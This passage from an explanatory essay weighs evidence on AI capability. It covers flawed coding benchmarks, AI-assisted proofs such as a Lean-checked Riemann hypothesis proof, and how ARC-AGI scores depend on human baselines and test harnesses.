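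OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with a final human check found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, while a separate review by engineers found faults in 249.

The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means about 587 tasks passed, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 faulty ones by the first count, or more than 100 by the second. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The model may have passed others through lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from memory,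 and no one can tell which from the score alone.

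## New results in mathematics and science

New research results are some of the best evidence on whether AI does more than retrieve, since a model can memorize the answer to a benchmark question but not an answer that nobody has found. They are also easy to exaggerate, because an announcement can leave out an expert's help or an old paper that already had the answer. It helps to ask who chose the problem, who supplied the method, whether the answer was already in print, and who checked it.

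### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several problems that the site listed as open. Bloom pointed out that "open" only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, so the method and the answer came from the people who wrote those papers.

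This was still useful, because a paper that solves a problem in passing or describes it in different terms is hard to find. But it was ordinary search, and it fits the retrieval view.

The solution of Erdős Problem 1196 in 2026 fits much less well. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve the roughly 60-year-old problem. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {5, 6, 10} is not, because 5 divides 10. ChatGPT came up with the main idea of the proof, and leading mathematicians verified it.

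Price chose the problem but, as an amateur, is unlikely to have supplied an idea that professionals had missed. The AI's contribution is therefore clearer than in some more famous cases, where the human partner was an expert. The problem may have stayed open partly because it was little known, but that would not mean the solution was retrieved.

Hector Zenil of King's College London, whom Nautilus interviewed, is more sceptical. His team tested whether models could compress data into a rule and predict what comes next. The models did badly as the problems became more complex, and newer models did worse than older ones. He concludes that models patch together things they have seen and can do nothing new once those run out. Yet he also says that AI systems have recently solved 50-year-old problems very creatively, which he attributes to their links with symbolic software. If that software is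 a proof checker, it can only check ideas, so the creative part would still have to come from the model.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The most important case so far concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 too high (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). For the first trillion numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and the error is 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*). The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how large this error can become.

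In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, and mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all these other points have a real part of 1/2.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part b, its wave grows roughly like x to the power b. With b = 1/2, that is about a million when x is a trillion, whereas b = 0.6 would give about 16 million. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x is always less than

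√x · ln x ÷ 8π

once x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this comes to about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the primes. Computers can check the hypothesis for particular zeros, but only a proof can rule out a stray one further along.

Claude had already produced a smaller result on the subject in August, raising the share of zeros that mathematicians know to be on the line. The paper names Claude (2026) as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself, which Claude could not do. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said, fairly at the time, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

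### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He chose the problem himself. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that, after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a television channel that solving it was his dream. It also reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

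The work with Claude took about six weeks. A timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled begins on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions.

Alpöge set the direction, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has each solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If every solution is a root 20 times, there can be at most 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 solutions.

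Stepanov used derivatives to detect repeated roots, since a polynomial and its derivative are both zero at such a root. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between different kinds of highly symmetric functions. Claude then worked out that the chain's length had to be about the square root of the size of the sum they were trying to bound. Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians.

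Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the proof's central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. As a much simpler example, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so it cannot be below a million. The proof uses a far more elaborate conflict of this kind to bound a sum over primes.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the proof, says that nearly all the difficulty lies in proving this bound. Given the bound, more familiar methods show that no zero lies to the right of the line. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so none lies to the left either.

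"Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. He admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". This makes it hard to believe that he supplied those parts himself, but it also limits how well he can explain where they came from. The division of credit, though not the correctness of the proof, depends largely on his word, and he works for the company that sells Claude. His announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false.

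No earlier paper contained the answer. This rules out the weak retrieval view, in which a model returns a stored answer. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a proof by conventional means on the same day, but Datta reports that it has gaps and that Masullo described it as incomplete.

The proof is consistent with the strong view, in which a model recombines stored methods. Stepanov's method was more than 50 years old, theta lifts were also known, and the proof relies on many published results. But the specialists who had worked on the problem knew these methods and had not solved it. If the proof is recombination, then recombination can solve problems that those specialists could not.

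### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than a readable paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step using fixed rules of logic.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Call the numbers 2k and 2m. The proof has to supply a number that gives the sum when doubled, and k + m works because

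2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

If the author supplies k + m + 1 instead, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a professor or a language model wrote it and however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient, but they can make a carelessly written statement true for reasons unrelated to the intended problem.

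In this case, people had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools later confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

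An author can also add unproved assumptions to a Lean file, and these may be hard to spot among 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking for them at the University of Waterloo and reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through the kernel. He used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to run the checks, but the kernel verifies the proofs, and he published his scripts so others can repeat the checks.

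The kernel could have a bug. Hindustan Times points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share the same mistake. Rubinstein therefore ran a second, independently written kernel, which accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. Mint (2026) reports that others used two checkers formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the tests on an exported copy that could not carry malicious code from the original files.

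On 21 November, the non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Human referees could not have read this much material in a day, and probably not at all. An error in the logic now seems very unlikely, which is not true of most new proofs of comparable importance.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

The size of the original release is little indication of the argument's depth. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge claimed a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but admitted on 23 November that this was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

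On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version that they had shortened with Claude's help to about 76,000 lines, roughly 0.4% of the original. It proves the same results, and Rubinstein and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it and found no errors. Most of the first version was evidently unnecessary, as one would expect from a search that keeps whatever passes the checker without looking for a shorter route.

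Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses that still need full proofs in readable form. Root.cz mentions two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and nobody has yet done a full independent review of either.

Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that the computer is much pickier than he is, but that he does not yet understand why the result is true. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* cites the writer and mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who went further and compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering.

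These are good reasons to want a better proof, but they do little to show that Claude didn't find a proof. The complaint is stronger if general capability includes teaching others what one has discovered. A human mathematician who could prove the theorem but not explain it would seem oddly limited. So far, neither Claude nor anyone working with it has produced a complete explanation that other experts have checked.

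The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, accepts that a formal check has taken place. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) says the announcement has "enormous historic significance" but that reaching rigorous human understanding will be arduous. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, the rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. Only people can receive the money. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

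### Where credit or correctness is less certain

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another of Clay's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found such a breakdown when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, so a breakdown of this kind can count as a solution.

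OpenAI wrote its result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026). The main uncertainty is about the method. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his and Alpöge's related results, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used Lean, and held back one result because its check had not finished.

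Buckmaster then accused an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Their dispute does not affect whether the theorem is true. The earlier work matters more for judging what AI can do. People had already laid out a promising route, so the agents may have had to discover less of it than the announcement suggested. In its December update, Clay still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled and said it was following how mathematicians' understanding developed.

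In October, OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported. According to Landymore, the proofs OpenAI has released are as long and incomprehensible as Alpöge's. A large number of manuscripts is impressive only if the results are correct and worth having. Lean can establish whether the formalized results are correct, but people have to judge the value of all of them.

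Two further results show how a Lean proof can be less secure than it sounds. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979, and it is related to the question of whether P equals NP. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) quotes the caveat in Anthropic's paper that whether the formal statements match the intended claims "was judged only by AI readers". Six days later, Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof that assumes three outside results. The table compares these results with the Riemann proof and two results in physics.

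| Result | Machine check of the steps | What experts still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Complete | A readable argument |
| VP and VNP (Anthropic) | Complete | That the formal statements say what they should |
| Axiom Math's extension | Complete, if three outside results hold | That the three assumptions match published theorems |
| Standard Model on a lattice | Lean proofs accompany the paper | That the construction meets further physical conditions |
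| Quantum gravity preprint | None reported | That the derivation is right, and that it describes nature |

The Standard Model describes the known particles and the forces between them, except gravity. To calculate with such theories, physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, but for decades they have had trouble doing this for the whole model. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist who was visiting OpenAI, supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. VentureBeat quotes Craig as calling the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Lean can check the mathematics, but not whether the lattice version will become the right physical theory as the grid gets finer.

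### The quantum gravity preprint

The gravity result is more ambitious and has been checked the least. Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. When physicists apply quantum theory to gravity by studying small ripples on a fixed background, some calculations give infinite answers. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a method without a fixed background.

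He starts with a region enclosed by two cones of light rays, one spreading out from an event and the other converging on a later event. He solves the equations that gravity must satisfy on these cones and turns the result into a quantum theory of the region. He then joins neighbouring regions to describe a larger piece of spacetime, by summing over the possible states of their shared boundary. He claims each of these sums is finite, including one for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, which gives an infinite answer in the usual approximation.

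As tests, Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations as an approximation and recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, which in suitable units is

S = A ÷ 4,

where A is the area of its horizon. He also obtains a small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. A correct theory should pass all these tests, but physicists already knew the answers. A researcher or a model can keep adjusting a derivation until it gives a known number, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

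It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from the physicist's. Chandrasekaran works at Stanford University and on OpenAI's reasoning team. VentureBeat reports that he used about 400 million tokens with GPT-6 Astra, several thousand times the length of the 83-page paper. But his reference list includes several of his own earlier papers on closely related questions, so he may already have had much of the approach. Others were pursuing similar ideas. *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026), released in July, applied quantum theory to gravity on surfaces made of light rays, but only in an approximation that assumes small disturbances.

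VentureBeat calls the preprint "unverified and actively contested". If it holds up, it will be important evidence that AI can help create the kind of theory Hassabis asks for. So far, it is evidence that a physicist and a model can produce a detailed proposal that other physicists take seriously enough to debate.

### How far success in mathematics carries over

A strict checker makes it much easier to get good work out of an unreliable model. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, and the model gets each of them right on one try in ten. Without any checking, the chance that it gets all 20 right in a single attempt is

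0.1²⁰,

which is effectively zero. If a checker tests each result separately, the model needs ten tries on average for each, or 200 in total. It can then succeed despite being wrong 90% of the time, as long as it has the right list of intermediate results.

Most fields have no such checker. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is right, and that a reviewer accepts every right idea and 1% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted ideas that are right is only

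0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

More than 90% of the ideas that pass review would be wrong, even though the reviewer rarely misjudges an idea. A proof checker's error rate is so close to zero that this problem almost disappears.

The same checks supply rewards for training, an advantage that history and law lack. In experimental science, experiments provide a strict test, but a laboratory can't run thousands of attempts overnight as a computer can.

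Some of what Claude did should still be useful elsewhere. Scientists in every field adapt methods from simpler settings to harder ones, and a checker doesn't show which method to adapt. But in the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the method, and the question had been precise since 1859. Much scientific work is finding a question that is worth asking and clear enough to answer. VentureBeat notes that in November's results, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

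Outside the checkable fields, experts also have to check the results, and models don't speed that up by writing more. If one in ten preprints like the one on gravity were right, and a physicist needed a month to check each, finding a correct theory would take ten months of expert work on average, even if the model wrote all ten in an afternoon.

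## Learning unfamiliar tasks

Language models have trained on more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a model's new proof is weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of task it has never practised. In 2023, François Chollet described models as stores of small programs. He thinks coping with unfamiliar kinds of tasks is the main sign of intelligence, and he has designed three generations of tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure it.

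### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new competence a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs.

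The definition has four parts. Priors are whatever the system has that bears on a task before it starts. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the practice, and it is zero if the simplest solution that works in practice also works in the test. Scope is the range of tasks that the measure covers. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in the scope, of

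skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with 2 units of priors. One needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 14. The first scores 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 and the second 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05, although they would score the same on final performance alone.

Skill alone is a poor measure of general capability because developers can produce it by supplying enough data. A programmer can make a program play noughts and crosses perfectly by storing the best move for each of the game's 5,478 positions, but that table is useless on a four-by-four board. Training on huge numbers of examples can have a similar effect in harder tasks, because the more situations the examples cover, the less the system has to work out for itself.

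*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The formula is also hard to apply, because nobody has a common unit for what a child inherits and what a network has absorbed from the web. To get around this, Chollet chose tasks that need very little prior knowledge, and only knowledge that everyone has.

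### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 definition, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A puzzle might have two such pairs. In the first, the "before" grid has a red square of four cells on the left and a single blue cell on the right, and only the red square remains in the "after" grid. The rule could be to remove anything blue, to keep whatever is on the left, or to keep the largest shape. In the second pair, a red shape of two cells is on the left and a blue line of three cells is on the right, and only the blue line remains. Only "keep the largest shape" fits both pairs. The new grid has a green shape of five cells and a yellow one of six, so the answer is a grid with only the yellow shape.

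The solver needs to know what an object is and how to compare sizes, but doesn't need any facts about the world. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a stored answer to one doesn't help with the next.

People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The puzzles were much harder for computers. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute force. It had a library of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and tried combinations until one turned every "before" grid into its "after" grid. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step combinations but a trillion six-step ones, so this kind of search soon becomes impractical. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%.

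### Was o3 searching?

In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 when it made six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% when it made 1,024. Ordinary language models had done badly on the test for years, even as they grew larger. The version he tested had trained on some of the public puzzles, but not on the ones in the test.

OpenAI had published little about how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator, much as a chess program searches through moves. Researchers at OpenAI described it more simply, as a language model they had trained further with reinforcement learning.

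The two descriptions are compatible, because training can teach a model to propose a rule, notice that it fails on the second pair of grids and propose another within one chain of thought. Making 1,024 attempts instead of six is more plainly a search, and it raised the score by almost 12 points. The test puzzles were new to o3, so it was not looking up stored answers in either case.

This result doesn't rule out the strong version of the retrieval view, that models recombine stored methods, and the foundation itself holds a similar view. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and if their training in it can include an exact check of the answers. They depend on training for the task as much as earlier models did, but they now learn chains of reasoning instead of the task data. The report contrasts this with human reasoning, which it considers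 independent of knowledge of a field. That seems to overstate human ability, since few people reason well about contract law when they first encounter it.

### How the first two tests wore out

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles of the same kind that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%. eWeek reported early scores of 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro, at $200 a puzzle, and an average of 60% for a panel of people, at $17. According to ARC Prize, by December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of a Google model had reached 54% at $30. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the table in ARC Prize's *Results*.

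Some of this rise probably came from training on puzzles similar to those in the test. A developer can have a model invent thousands of them, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. ARC files use these codes, but the prompt included neither the codes nor the name of the test. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

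A much smaller, specialized model can also score well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone in about four hours on one chip. The network cannot write a sentence, but it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. That is roughly o3's lower score, although o3 faced a different set. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved only about 17%, so most of its skill did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't prove general ability, though it is stronger evidence when the model was built to do other things.

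### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use, at most, five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

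To prevent shortcuts, the designers rejected any level that random moves solved more than once in 10,000 tries. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. The public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores and share few mechanics with them, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the older tests.

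The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a system completes, it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a cap of 1 under the original rules. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. In official runs the second system would not get even that, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number.

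A model can complete some levels and still have a very low total score, because later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first level, using twice as many actions as a human, scores 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%, for the game.

### Which human?

At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation switched to the median among players who completed the level, to make the baseline less sensitive to one lucky run, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. It also raised the maximum score for a level to 1.15, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly weak result on another, though no game can score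 more than 100%.

The choice of human baseline affects the score considerably. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 90 actions. A system that takes 50 actions scores (25 ÷ 50)² = 25% against the second-best player, but (40 ÷ 50)² = 64% against the median. The person who took 90 actions scores only 20% against the median, even though they solved the level.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread for the same reason. It means that at least two of about ten people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between "100%" for people and "under 1%" for AI "basically p-hacking", because the scoring guarantees a high human figure and heavily penalizes anything below it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates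 from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Selection adds to the problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post about the previous test, points out that some puzzles too hard for most people will pass a two-solver rule by chance. With ten testers, a game that only 10% of people can solve has a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

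of finding two solvers. The foundation tried out 414 candidate games, so a few of these may have slipped through, although it reports that six or more people solved many of the games.

None of this strengthens the case for the early models, which scored below 1% under both sets of rules, but it does affect what "human level" means for the later ones. A score of 100% roughly matches the people who succeeded, and the average tester scores well below that.

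### What went wrong in the early runs

ARC Prize records every move and the model's visible reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used coding agents to help review 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, and checked the findings by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%.

Most often, the models noticed what a key did but did not work out what it was for. In a game about painting, Opus found by the fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another poured the paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the target pattern, and scored zero.

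The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and so wasted its moves. One would expect such mistakes from a system that retrieves the nearest stored case.

Some wins were accidental. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them.

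### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI offered another explanation for some of these failures. In the official harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every action. It can still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a 64 × 64 grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the history has room for about 43 grids, and some levels need more than 43 moves.

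In July 2026, OpenAI changed these two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and had the model summarize a long history (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for everyone to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

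Scores in the official harness, now called the Standard harness, were also rising quickly. The table gives results on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

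The foundation also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
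|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the 99.9% that many reports cite for Astra came from a different harness than Sol's score. The fair comparison still shows an eightfold rise in two months.

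As the bottom rows of the table show, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps. In the Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off. If that setting works as its name suggests, there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement came from keeping a better record of the game.

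The right score depends on what counts as the system. The foundation originally objected to harnesses that contain human strategies for the games, and it had good evidence for that objection. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game, up from zero, but still scored zero on another. The Adapter, however, contains no strategies, and any developer can use the same features for other work. People also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes the model's thoughts between moves makes the comparison with people less fair.

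The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. The foundation now publishes both results. The 99.9% seems to me the more relevant figure for whether current AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because customers can use the model with the setup that produced it.

### How Astra played

Astra invented a shorthand for each game in its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a coloured mechanism. When the foundation's testers let it run code in a third harness, it wrote programs for maze navigation, fighting and patrol movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had no check of this kind when it mistook pushing for teleporting.

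With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could solve the games.

Some of Astra's lead over people may come from the scoring, which counts moves but not thinking. The human players received $5 for each game they completed and nothing for using fewer moves, so it made sense for them to press keys and see what happened. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it cost about 27 times as much. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

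### Why a full score does not prove AGI

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, Astra's result is real progress, and the foundation counts it as such. But the foundation also said at the launch that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI.

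Chollet's main argument for the test was that any true AGI would eventually solve it, because ordinary people can. But solving it would not prove that a system is an AGI. All the games have the same small grid and few controls, their rules never change by chance, and every level has a definite end. A new employee has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has stated clearly, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right.

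The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience, by counting actions, but not priors. The designers tried to hold priors constant by using only basic ideas about objects, space and movement. If a developer trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same type, the model would start with far more relevant knowledge than a person with no preparation, and would still get full credit for learning quickly. The foundation warns about this kind of training, but nobody can detect it from the score alone.

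By late November, the foundation's results page listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to the Adapter result, so these scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%. Models from several companies can now learn the games, but far from all models can. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.6% on the games, so a model can be good at finding a rule in given examples and still be poor at working out what to do.

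ARC-AGI-3 can therefore no longer distinguish between the leading models. The foundation is considering how a new test might measure open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, but in November its results page still listed only the three existing tests.

### Learning that lasts

ARC Prize sometimes uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next. Hassabis and others who list continual learning as a gap in current systems mean learning that lasts after the session ends. The choice of harness affects only what a model can retain during a game, so even Astra's 99.9% score is not evidence of this lasting kind of learning.

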